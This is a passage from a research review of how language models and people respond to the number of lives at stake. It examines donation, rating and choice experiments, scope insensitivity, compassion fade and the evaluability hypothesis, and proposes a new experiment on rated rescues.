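The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance (uncertainty range 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from the preferred outcome, whereas urging the model to do well helped in 25. A larger gap between the two fitted values didn't help either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better writing than a competition with no stated outcome. Turning on reasoning in the essay task made no difference.

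The other rows rule out some simple explanations. The models could write better than they did, and the judges could detect the difference. Harmful outcomes affected the writing, so the models did not simply ignore the sentence about the sponsor. But those outcomes may have had an effect only because training had taught the models to avoid harmful causes.

The result is strong evidence against treating the fitted values as goals that drive a model's behaviour in general. It is much weaker evidence that the curves misdescribe the models' choices, because nobody asked the models to choose between the outcomes while they were writing. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice on donations followed their measured preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the number of lives saved,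 because the better-ranked outcome could also differ in who was saved.

### Which parts of the curve survive

*Utility Engineering* reports that its fitted values hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, renamed the options or put long software logs before the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. Five models faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but rankings within categories moved, and the median change in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. The models could reason at some length before answering, but the general pattern was the same when they had to answer immediately.

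Both findings can be true because small changes in value produce large changes in the exchange rate. If the slope a stays constant, multiplying the rate by 2.47 requires the gap to change by a × ln 2.47, or 0.90a. With a slope of 0.3, that is 0.27 on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. A shift of that size would hardly affect the correlation between two sets of values, but it would change a rate of ten to one into 25 to one or four to one. The high correlations in *Utility Engineering* are therefore weak evidence that the rates are stable.

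The preference for saving more people from the same group is the best-supported part of the curve. It appeared in all seven models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, and neither the doubts about news nor those about nationality give a reason to expect it to reverse. The rates between groups have much less support. They shrink when models are told that only one rescue can happen, depend on labels, and vary with the writing task, so the ten-to-one rate describes GPT-4o's answers to one prompt rather than a fixed value it places on an American life.

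The slope lies somewhere in between. Bad news in proportion to the number of rescues would leave it unchanged, but indiscriminate position bias would flatten it, and reasoning might make it steeper. Trhlik and colleagues' median doesn't show whether the slope or the gap changed, since a change in either alters the rate. To find out, researchers would need to repeat choices between different numbers of people from the same country in each writing task and report the slope separately.

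## Weak response to numbers in ratings and donations

The best evidence that models prefer saving more people comes from questions that show two numbers side by side. Donation and rating tasks usually show only one number, and models' donations and ratings often change little as that number grows, or even fall. Psychologists and economists reported this pattern in people long before anyone tested language models for it, though some of their best-known results have not held up.

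### Birds in oil ponds

In the classic example, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers in two Atlanta malls about migratory waterfowl that die in open ponds of waste oil. Wire nets over the ponds would prevent the deaths but raise the price of oil products. Each shopper stated the most their household would agree to pay per year. The questionnaire had three versions, in which the nets would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

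| Birds saved per year | Average offer | Median offer | Average if value were proportional | Average on a square-root curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | $80 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | $800 | $253 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | $8,000 | $800 |

The last two columns start from the $80 that people offered for 2,000 birds. Each version had between 281 and 288 usable answers, which varied so much that the $8 rise from the smallest number of birds to the largest has a standard error of about $15 and could easily be due to chance. An $8 rise corresponds to a power curve with an exponent of 0.02. Even if the offer rose to $117, roughly the top of the 95% range, the exponent would be only 0.08, well below the 0.32 that describes people's judgments of war deaths.

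Few households could pay $8,000 a year for birds, but most could have paid more than $25. A better explanation for the flat answers is that people may have guessed what the nets would cost, which doesn't depend on how many birds land in the ponds. Many participants did this in the focus groups that Desvousges and colleagues ran beforehand. The final questionnaire told people in bold type to think about what the birds were worth to them, but this may not have worked for everyone. It also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the waterfowl on that migration route, so anyone who thought in percentages saw a small problem in every version.

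The oil company Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, when it expected to face damage claims based on such surveys. The researchers say that Exxon did not influence the choice of topics or how they carried out the studies. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a defence of the method, points to the oil industry's role in the criticism and argues that people are unlikely to be insensitive to scope in general. Many other surveys have found that people offer more money for larger benefits. The birds survey is good evidence that answers can stay almost the same when the number of birds increases a hundredfold, but it doesn't establish that they usually do.

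### One child or several

Some experiments have found that gifts to children in need shrink as the number of children grows, a pattern known as compassion fade. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) showed Swedish students photographs and short descriptions of poor children and asked how much they would give. The table shows the average gifts in kronor. The maximum gift in the first three rows was 70 kronor.

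| Task | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined gift | 37.7 | 26.3 | not tested |
| Real gift | 24.5 | 21.5 | not tested |
| Several gifts, one of them paid out | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Imagined gift, unrelated children | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Imagined gift, children from one family | not tested | 32.9 | 32.1 |

Gifts begin to fall with the second child, but the evidence is uneven. The difference between the real gifts in the second row is significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that gifts might rise. The last two rows come from an experiment with only about 26 students per condition. In that experiment, one child, two siblings and eight siblings all received about 32 kronor, so presenting the children as a family removed the fall but did not make gifts increase with the number of children.

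Ratings followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 5, students rated their positive feelings about helping at 3.4 for one child, 3.0 for two unrelated children and 2.6 for eight. Their ratings of how much the children needed help were 3.0, 2.7 and 2.9, so they rated eight children as no needier than one. Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that the value people put on saving lives may rise more slowly with each added life and then decline.

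People also tend to give more to a particular person than to an anonymous group, which is called the identifiable victim effect. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let participants donate any of the $5 they had earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave more than those who read statistics about food shortages affecting millions. Participants who first solved arithmetic problems or learned about the effect gave less to Rokia, but no more to the millions. Small and colleagues think most donors choose by how they feel about the cause, rather than by calculating how much good their money will do.

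Kogut and Ritov reported in 2005 that identifying details increased contributions only for single victims. Their participants said how much they would contribute to treatment for one sick child or for eight, with or without such details. The average amount was 53 for one child and 30 for eight with the details, and 36 for one child and 45 for eight without them. Each average comes from only about 26 to 30 people.

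Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated the experiment with about 230 people per condition and found none of these effects. The average responses, on their own scale, were 2.75 for one identified child, 2.85 for one unidentified child, 2.72 for eight identified children and 2.70 for eight unidentified children.

Later work also casts doubt on the result by Small and colleagues. FORRT's atlas entry for *Sympathy and callousness* lists one replication, by Maier and colleagues, who found no effect. They also reanalysed an earlier review of 22 experiments, which had reported a small average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving more. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

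The evidence for compassion fade is more mixed. *Helping one or helping many?* (2019) combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that larger groups received less help, partly because people expected to make less of a difference. But *Compassion for all* reports that real online donations contradict compassion fade. Among the other recent studies that Majumder and colleagues list, one found more help for three adults than for one, and another found more compassion for eight children than for one.

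It is therefore doubtful that people generally give less to larger groups. But in the failed replication by Majumder and colleagues, eight children received almost exactly as much as one, so it doesn't show people responding to numbers either. Whether giving the same amount is a mistake depends on the cost of treatment. In the version of Kogut and Ritov's experiment that Västfjäll and colleagues describe, treating eight children cost the same in total as treating one. A contribution to the group therefore did far more good, and a donor who valued lives in proportion to their number had a strong reason to give more.

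### Giving $5 to a named child

In *Does Chat-GPT display 'Scope Insensitivity'?*, one of the first such tests on a language model, a blogger told GPT-3.5 that a problem kept some share of a company's employees from working one day a week, and asked what percentage of revenue the company should spend on solving it. The model gave the same answer for every share above 25%, and that answer hardly changed when the affected employees could not work at all. Asking the model to state its reasoning didn't help, but the insensitivity disappeared when the blogger put all the questions into a single chat, starting with the smallest share. This was a quick, informal test of an old model, and its questions did not involve lives.

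Raiyan asked the same question about people in need, collecting 51,955 usable answers from 16 models across ten experiments in March and April 2026. The design closely follows that of Small and colleagues. The model reads that it has just earned $5.00 for completing a survey and may donate any whole number of dollars to a charity working on a food crisis. It then reads about either one named child, such as Rokia, or shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries.

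The table gives the average gifts in Experiment 1. The last column is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the gifts.

| Model | Named child | Statistical group | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | +$1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | +$1.60 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, post-trained | $5.00 | $4.01 | +$0.99 | 1.38 |
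| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | +$0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | +$0.89 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | +$0.71 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | +$0.86 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | +$0.40 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | +$0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, post-trained | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −$0.15 | −0.19 |
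| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, base (few usable answers) | $1.40 | $3.00 | −$1.60 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

The differences in dollars are easier to interpret than d, which becomes large whenever a model's answers barely vary. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the named child 5 cents less and GPT-OSS-20B gave 15 cents less, yet Claude has the larger d. Gemini 3.1 Pro always gave the named child the $5 maximum, so it might have favoured the child more strongly with a higher limit. The limit also makes it impossible to tell whether the two models that gave $5 to everyone had a preference.

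Raiyan reports an overall d of 0.22, about twice the average of 0.10 in the earlier review of experiments on people. But when Raiyan splits all the trials by temperature, d is 0.24 at temperature 0 and only 0.10 at temperature 0.7, where about three-quarters of the trials were. That 0.10 is the same as the earlier review's average, which publication bias had probably inflated.

Some models favored the named child at one temperature and the group at the other. GPT-5.2 gave the child 40 cents more than the group at temperature 0 and $1.00 less at 0.7. GPT-OSS-120B went from giving the child 40 cents less to giving $2.20 more. Raiyan takes this as a sign of conflicting tendencies within the models, but there may be a more mundane explanation.

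At temperature 0.7, 13 of the models gave 50 answers in each condition, apparently ten for each of five descriptions. The average of 50 whole-dollar gifts can be any multiple of two cents, but all 26 averages that Raiyan reports for these models are multiples of 20 cents. This would happen if each model gave the same answer all ten times it read a description. If so, each average contains only about five independent answers, and a few unusual ones could reverse the result. The large differences between models still deserve attention, but their very small p-values are unreliable.

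### Reasoning about the donation

In Experiment 6, Raiyan added an instruction to reason before answering. In the "step by step" version, Raiyan asked the model to consider the situation, the donation's impact, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money. The empathetic version covered the victims' feelings and daily lives, and the utilitarian version covered lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare.

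| Instruction | Named child | Statistical group | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | +$0.17 | 0.15 |
| Step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | +$0.42 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | +$0.29 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

Surprisingly, the step-by-step instruction widened the gap even though it explicitly mentions the number of people helped. Raiyan suggests that each sentence of reasoning adds to the sympathy in the one before, but did not check this against the models' written reasoning. The utilitarian instruction removed the gap mainly by raising gifts to the group, which rose by 40 cents, while gifts to the child rose by 15 cents. In the human experiments, by contrast, thinking analytically lowered gifts to Rokia and did not raise gifts to the group.

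The answer format makes it unclear how much the models reasoned. The prompt told them to think first, but then required a reply in "EXACTLY this format", beginning with the donation and ending with a short explanation. A model that followed the format and had no separate reasoning mode would have chosen the amount before writing any reasons. The table may therefore partly show how models react to words such as "suffering" and "cost-effectiveness" in a prompt, rather than how deliberation changes their choices.

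In Experiment 5, models gave the named child $2.84 after answering five arithmetic problems and $3.35 after describing their feelings about words such as "baby" and "home". Gifts to the group hardly differed. This resembles the human result, but the experiment had no neutral condition, so it can't show whether arithmetic lowered gifts to the child or describing feelings raised them.

In Experiment 2, telling models about the identifiable victim effect had the opposite result from the one in people. Gifts to the child stayed the same, and gifts to the group fell by 18 cents. When asked, the models explained the effect correctly 94.5% of the time, so knowing about it was not enough to remove it.

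### From one victim to three million

Experiment 1 compares a person with a statistic, so it can't isolate the response to number. Experiment 7 varies the number itself, with 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 children facing hunger in Mali. Across 2,492 answers, the average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million.

A fitted line in which gifts change by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in the number accounts for 6% of the variation in gifts. Given the spread of the answers, that amount is a drop of about 11 cents. The 6% understates how strongly particular models reacted, because much of the remaining variation comes from some models giving more than others whatever the number. The number accounted for 33% of the variation for LLaMA 3 70B and none for Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3 235B.

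Raiyan interprets the zeros as complete neglect of scale. The $5 limit explains Granite's zeros equally well, since Granite gave nearly everyone the maximum in Experiment 1. The limit constrained Qwen3 less in that experiment, so its flat answers are more likely to reflect a real lack of response to scale.

A straight line accounts for 2% of the variation. The logarithmic line fits better, and Raiyan concludes that the models show diminishing sensitivity. But the comparison puts the straight line at a disadvantage, because on an evenly spaced axis from 1 to 3,000,000, the numbers from 1 to 1,000 practically coincide and 100,000 is only 3% of the way along. Fitting a straight line therefore does little more than compare the largest number with all the others.

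The line slopes downwards, as in compassion fade, whereas diminishing sensitivity would still produce a slight rise. The result also resembles psychophysical numbing, in which people value saving a given number of lives less when more people are at risk.

Giving less to three million children than to one doesn't prove that the models valued the larger group less, because the budget stayed at $5 and the published prompts don't specify how many children a dollar saves. Divided among three million children, $5 is less than a thousandth of a cent each. Someone who wants to make a noticeable difference to a child therefore has a reason to give less, and the 2019 review found that this kind of thinking partly explains why people help large groups less. The prompt also mistakenly says that the money will go to southern Africa and Ethiopia, although the children are in Mali, in West Africa.

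In Raiyan's example, the single child is Amara, aged six, while the larger groups are described only by the number of children. Part of the decline in gifts may therefore be an identifiable victim effect. This effect probably does not explain all of the decline, because a name would cause one drop between one child and ten, and Raiyan describes a fairly steady decline across the whole range. Vivid comparisons, such as 100,000 children filling a football stadium, raised the gifts for the two largest groups somewhat but did not stop the decline.

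A more serious problem is that every experiment after the first used a system prompt telling the models that they were participants in a behavioural economics study and should "answer naturally and honestly as a person would". Compassion fade and the identifiable victim effect are famous findings in that field. A model that gives less to three million children may be predicting what a human participant would do, so the experiment may be measuring the model's predictions about people. Raiyan could test this by rerunning Experiment 7 without the role, as in part of Experiment 1.

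### One child and eight children

Experiment 8 repeats Kogut and Ritov's comparison of one sick child with eight, but makes the two cases more alike. In the most detailed version, all eight children have names, ages and personal details, so the single child is no longer the only one described individually.

| Description | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No identifying details | $3.33 | $3.13 |
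| Full story for every child | $3.598 | $3.594 |

With full stories, the average gifts to one child and to a group of eight differed by less than half a cent. Without details, the group received 20 cents less than the single child. Identifying the children therefore raised gifts to the group more than gifts to the single child, the reverse of what Kogut and Ritov found.

Raiyan calls the equal gifts "perfect quantity neglect", which is a fair description of the answers. Whether it is also a fair criticism of the models' values depends on the cost of treatment, which isn't in the prompt. If treating eight children costs eight times as much as treating one, $3.60 buys the same amount of treatment in both cases, and a donor who counts every life equally might give equal amounts. If the total cost is the same for eight children as for one, the money does eight times as much good for the group,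 and equal gifts look like a mistake.

The models' ratings of their own distress statistically accounted for 27% of the effect of identification on gifts, while their ratings of sympathy accounted for 6%. This does not establish that something like distress drives the donations, because the required format puts the donation before the ratings. A model that follows the format has already written down its gift when it produces the ratings, so they may simply be consistent with that choice.

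A small change to the prompt would settle much of this. Researchers could state that the treatment costs the same total whether it saves one child or eight, and ask how worthwhile a $5 contribution would be instead of how much to give. The same money would then clearly do more good for the larger group, and the budget could no longer limit the answer. Equal ratings for the two contributions would be much harder to justify, unless the model had already given the single child the highest rating on the scale.

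## Judging numbers one at a time or side by side

A prompt that describes only eight sick children contains nothing to show whether eight is a lot. If it also describes a single sick child, the two numbers are easy to compare. Psychologists use the term "separate evaluation" for judging one option on its own and "joint evaluation" for judging several at once. The difference might explain why language models nearly always choose the larger of two groups but barely raise their ratings or gifts as the number of people grows.

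### Why some numbers are hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, argued that people find some features of an option hard to judge without a comparison. Such a feature has little influence when people see the option alone, and more when they see it next to another. Comparison adds much less to the influence of a feature that is easy to judge alone, so people's preference between two options can reverse when they see them together instead of separately.

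In one of his experiments, 112 students said what salary they would pay a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a language called KY and had average grades of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had grades of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and the rest saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

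| | 70 programs, grades of 3.0 | 10 programs, grades of 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $26,800 | $32,700 |
| Seen together | $33,200 | $31,200 |

The $2,000 gap in the bottom row could be due to chance, but the reversal between the rows is too large for that. The students knew what a good grade was, but few of them could say whether 10 programs was many until they saw 70 beside it.

A person can understand a number without having a standard for judging it. Hsee and colleagues describe a traveller who knows what $50 is worth but not whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. A language model may likewise represent 1,000 lives accurately but have no standard for scoring that number out of 100.

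People can also get a standard for judging a number from something other than a second option. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a fictional applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw a single exam score. Some knew nothing else about the exam, some knew the average score (1,250), and some knew the lowest and highest scores (1,100 and 1,400).

| What the student knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
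|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

The ratings rise by 0.7 points in the top row and by 5.3 in the bottom row, although no student compared two applicants. When people rate options separately, a flat curve can therefore mean that they have no standard for judging the number, even if they care about it.

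### People judging patients and victims

Most people agree that helping more patients is better, but it is hard to say whether three patients is many. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, makes this point and cites an experiment on donations to save polar bears. People who saw only one appeal were willing to give no more to save 200 bears than 100, while people who saw both were willing to give almost twice as much for the 200.

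Kogut and Ritov found a similar shift with identified children. A single child received more than a group when people saw only one appeal, but the two received equal amounts when people saw both. When people had to choose one to help, they more often chose the group. *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving* (Garinther, Arrow and Razavi, 2021) reports three online experiments with 1,348 people in which joint evaluation reversed the single victim's advantage. The polar bear results are more reliable evidence, because the advantage of a single child in separate evaluation has not replicated well.

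Erlandsson's own experiments allow a more direct comparison. Participants rated medical projects from 0 to 100, either alone or next to a rival project. The table shows the effect of treating two fewer patients for the same money. The middle column gives the fall in a project's average rating when participants saw it alone, and the last column gives the fall in its lead over the rival when they saw both.

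| Patients treated | Fall when seen alone | Fall next to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 relatives, cut to 1 | 2.3 | 12.7 |
| 6 Americans, cut to 4 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| 6 out of 6 in need, cut to 4 out of 4 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

In the first two rows, the missing patients have more than five times as large an effect in joint evaluation, though the ratios are rough and the falls in the middle column are small enough to be chance. In the third row, joint evaluation makes little difference, so seeing numbers side by side does not always strengthen the response to them.

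Choosing also differs from rating two options side by side. With four Americans in one project and six Poles in the other, 72% of Erlandsson's participants (splitting ties evenly) rated the larger group higher, but only 53% chose it when they had to pick one.

### Models rating sums of money

Marks and Vollberg used sums of money to compare the two ways of judging numbers in the same language models. One set of prompts offered the model an even chance of winning nothing or an amount between £0.20 and £12. The model rated how it would feel if it won, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Other prompts replaced the win with a loss, for a total of 20 wins and 20 losses.

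In separate evaluation, each outcome had its own prompt. In a memory condition, the prompt also contained the earlier questions and the model's answers. In joint evaluation, a single prompt listed all 40 outcomes and the model replied with 40 ratings. Nine post-trained models and one base model did the separate evaluation. Two of the post-trained models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, did all three versions, with 30 runs of each.

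The fitted curve for a win of x pounds is

rating = β × x^ρ,

where β is the rating for £1 and ρ is the exponent. Losses have a β and a ρ of their own. In separate evaluation the exponents of the nine post-trained models lay between 0.01 and 0.37. The table gives the exponents of the two models that did every version, first for gains and then for losses. Its last two rows come from a second task, in which the model imagined discovering that it owned a share whose price had just moved by 0.2% to 12%.

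| Model and task | One at a time | Earlier ratings in view | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, cash | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, cash | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5, shares | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, shares | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.99, 0.99 |

On Kimi's curves, winning £10 feels 1.6 times as good as winning £1 when the model rates one sum at a time and 9.1 times as good when it rates all the sums together.

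Ratings in separate evaluation are flat partly because the scale has a maximum. GPT-4o mini's fitted rating for winning £1 is already 47.9 out of 50, which leaves almost no room to rate £12 higher. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve is just as flat in the middle of the scale, at about 24 for winning 20 pence and 27 for winning £12. The scale left room for a higher rating, so the lack of a standard for judging the amounts is a better explanation of Claude's ratings.

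The straight lines in joint evaluation also call for caution. In 25 of its 30 runs with cash, GPT-5 nano returned the amount as the rating, such as 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it, which produces a perfect line without any judgment of worth. Kimi's curve for gains reaches almost exactly 50 at £12, the largest sum on the list, perhaps because the model stretched the list to fit the scale, as people also do. If the list had gone up to £120, £12 might have received a 5.

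Giving all its ratings in one list could also encourage a model to spread them out. The memory condition is a useful check because the model still gives one rating per prompt. The exponents rose there too, but individual runs varied widely, from nearly straight lines to something close to a step.

### Gains, losses and choices

Eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than equal losses when shown one sum at a time. Marks and Vollberg call this "silicon gain amplification". Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, with fitted ratings of 37.7 for winning £1 and −13.4 for losing it. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above that. People who did a similar task rated gains and losses about equally.

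The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same asymmetry, with 36.9 for winning £1 and 28.3 for losing it, so training on people's preferences is probably not the only cause. However, this model answered an older version of the prompt. Another possible cause is that positive words are more common than negative ones in human writing.

The asymmetry between gains and losses weakened when the models judged the numbers side by side. It disappeared for both models with shares and for GPT-5 nano with cash, while Kimi rated cash losses slightly more strongly than gains.

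The models also chose between gambles and sure amounts. The parameter λ measures how heavily a loss counts in these choices relative to an equal gain, so at λ = 1 they count the same. Estimates for people are around 2. Estimates for the nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. The highest was for Llama 4 Maverick, but no money-based formula fitted its choices well. The other eight were all below 1.2, so the models showed little loss aversion.

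Marks and Vollberg point out that choosing always involves comparing outcomes, which makes it more like joint evaluation than separate evaluation. Models can therefore treat gains and losses evenly when choosing, yet unevenly when rating each outcome separately. They found no reliable evidence that a model's own ratings predicted its choices better than the sums of money did.

All these outcomes were small sums of money, so the results may not carry over to lives. Sums in a list are easy to compare arithmetically, but a list of deaths might prompt the answer that every death is terrible, and the ratings could then stay the same whatever the number of deaths, even side by side.

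### One child and a general fund

Raiyan's Experiment 4 compared separate and joint evaluation of appeals for people in need. When models saw only one appeal, they gave an average of $2.94 to a named child and $2.78 to a statistical group (d = 0.14). In the joint condition, they could divide $5 among the named child, Rokia, a general fund for a food crisis affecting millions, and themselves. Raiyan reports that the child's advantage fell to d = 0.07 and lists joint evaluation among the methods that reduce the bias.

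The 0.07 does not compare the two causes side by side. It compares the $2.94 for a child alone with an average of $2.85 in the joint condition. Raiyan describes that average as the child's share of the joint budget, but elsewhere gives the share as $2.47. The amounts themselves tell a different story:

| | Named child | Group or general fund |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $2.94 | $2.78 |
| Sharing one budget | $2.47 | $1.28 |

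The gap grew from $0.16 to $1.19. The child received 84% of what a child received alone, while the group received only 46% of what a group received alone. The models held back another $1.31, which brings the total to $5.06. Rounding can't explain the extra six cents, so some answers probably broke the rule that the amounts must total $5, but that error is too small to account for the gap.

The millions received less than the one child even when they appeared side by side, so comparison doesn't remove the pull of a named child. This seems to count against the evaluability hypothesis, but the experiment is a poor test of whether comparison makes models respond to the number of people they can save. The prompt didn't specify how many people a dollar would help, whereas Rokia was described as receiving food, education and medical care. The models were also playing human participants, as in the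 experiment on numbers of victims.

### Does comparison explain the gap between choices and ratings?

In a self-driving car dilemma, a model sees both groups and can tell which is larger. In most rating and donation tasks, it sees one number and has nothing to compare it with, so its answer barely changes with the number. Marks and Vollberg's results support this explanation, since the same two models' ratings changed little when they saw the numbers one at a time and sharply when they saw them side by side. The early test of GPT-3.5 on company spending also supports it, because the insensitivity disappeared once all the questions appeared in a single chat.

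But models could choose the larger group just as often even if comparison didn't change how they value lives, because a value curve that rises only slightly still favours the larger group every time. If this is the whole explanation, ratings should stay nearly flat even when the model sees all the numbers together, whereas they should rise more steeply with group size if comparison gives the model a standard it lacked.

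A missing standard also predicts flat gifts, so it can't explain why models gave less as the number of children in need rose.

The studies differ in too many ways to settle the matter:

| | Car dilemmas | Donations by number of victims | Ratings of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the number counts | people spared | children in need | pounds won or lost |
| Range | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3,000,000 | 0.2 to 12 |
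| Amounts in view | two groups | one | one, or up to 40 |
| Possible answers | either group | $0 to $5 | −50 to 50 |

The models also differ. The contrast between choices and gifts could come from the limit on gifts, or from the difference between saving people and only being given the number in need.

Even if comparison makes the response steeper, the steeper response isn't always better. Hsee and Zhang (2004) imagine someone choosing between an interesting job at $60,000 and a tedious one at $70,000. The extra $10,000 looks important when the jobs are side by side, but the person will later live with one salary and nothing to compare it with, so the extra money may add less happiness than expected. This worry is much weaker when lives are at stake, because a rescue is worth as much to the people it saves whether or not the planner compared it with another one.

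### An experiment on lives

The money experiment needs only a few changes to cover lives. Each prompt could describe a rescue team that can save N people who would otherwise die. The mission is certain to succeed, costs the same whatever N is, and leaves nobody else in danger. Without playing a role, the model would rate how much good the mission would do, from 0 (none) to 100 (a very large amount).

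Suitable values of N are 20, 40, 60, 100, 200, 400, 600 and 1,000. A model that values lives in proportion to their number can then give whole-number ratings of 2, 4, 6, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100. It can't copy N as its rating the way GPT-5 nano did, because 1,000 is off the scale. Starting at 20 also avoids a special response to a single victim.

The same model would rate the same eight rescues in three conditions, with the same temperature and reasoning setting:

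1. The prompt describes one rescue and nothing else.
2. The prompt describes one rescue, after the model's earlier ratings of the others in random order.
3. The prompt lists all eight rescues in random order and asks for a rating of only one of them.

Asking for a single rating in the third condition keeps the answer format the same throughout, which the money experiment did not do. For each condition, the experimenter fits

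rating = c × N^α

and compares the three exponents. The differences should be easy to see. With α = 0.2, saving 1,000 people gets about twice the rating of saving 20, and with α = 0.95 it gets about 41 times the rating. The model would also choose between pairs of the same rescues, so that the ratings and choices involve the same numbers.

| Exponent alone | Exponent with all eight in view | Most likely explanation |
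|---|---|---|
| Low | Near 1 | Comparison supplies a missing standard |
| Low | Low | The value curve is flat, and choices hide this |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Flat gifts come from the budget, the role or the wording |

If the first pattern appears, two further checks would show how comparing the numbers affects the ratings. One describes a single rescue but adds that such missions save between 20 and 1,000 people. If that alone raises the exponent, the model was missing only the range, like the students who saw one exam score. The other shortens the list to end at 200. If the rating for saving 200 people then jumps from 20 to 100, the model is stretching whatever list it sees to fit the scale, and a straight line would be weak evidence of how much it values each life.

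## Saving a larger share or a larger number

The rescue teams in that experiment save everyone in danger. Real rescues often save only some of the people at risk, so the share saved is S/N, where S is the number of people saved and N is the number at risk. Suppose a drug will save 90 of the 100 patients on one hospital ward, while 900 patients on other wards have the same illness and won't get the drug. It saves 90% of the patients on the ward, but only 9% of the hospital's patients with the illness. The group counted in N is the reference group, and switching to a different one changes the share saved even though the same people live.

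Psychologists use the term proportion dominance for people's tendency to give more weight to the share of lives saved than to the number. In a related pattern, psychophysical numbing, people value the same rescue less when more people are at risk. Either could make a language model look insensitive to scope, because a programme often saves a smaller share of the people at risk in a larger emergency.

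### Weighing the share against the number

A simple formula measures the pull of the share:

value = S × (S/N)^β

If β is 0, value is proportional to the number saved. As β grows, the share matters more, until it decides almost everything.

A programme that saves 90 of 100 people and one that saves 150 of 1,000 are equally good when 90 × 0.9^β = 150 × 0.15^β. This simplifies to 6^β = 5/3, so β = ln(5/3)/ln 6, or about 0.29. A chooser with a larger β prefers the first programme, which saves 60 fewer people.

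That preference is hard to defend to the people at risk. People who didn't know which group they were in would choose the second programme, as in Taurek's Coast Guard case, because it gives each of them a 14% chance of rescue instead of 8%.

Even a weak preference for larger shares can lead a chooser to save the 90, though, if its sensitivity to numbers diminishes. The formula then becomes S^α × (S/N)^β, and the choice switches at β = 0.29α. With a square root (α = 0.5), a β of 0.14 is enough. Consistent choices between such programmes therefore reveal only the ratio of β to α, and a model might favour the larger share mainly because it responds weakly to numbers.

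### Clean water for refugee camps

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues coined the term "psychophysical numbing" in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. In their first study, 54 students played a government official comparing programmes that cost about the same. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000, so the first would save 41% of its camp and the second 1.8%.

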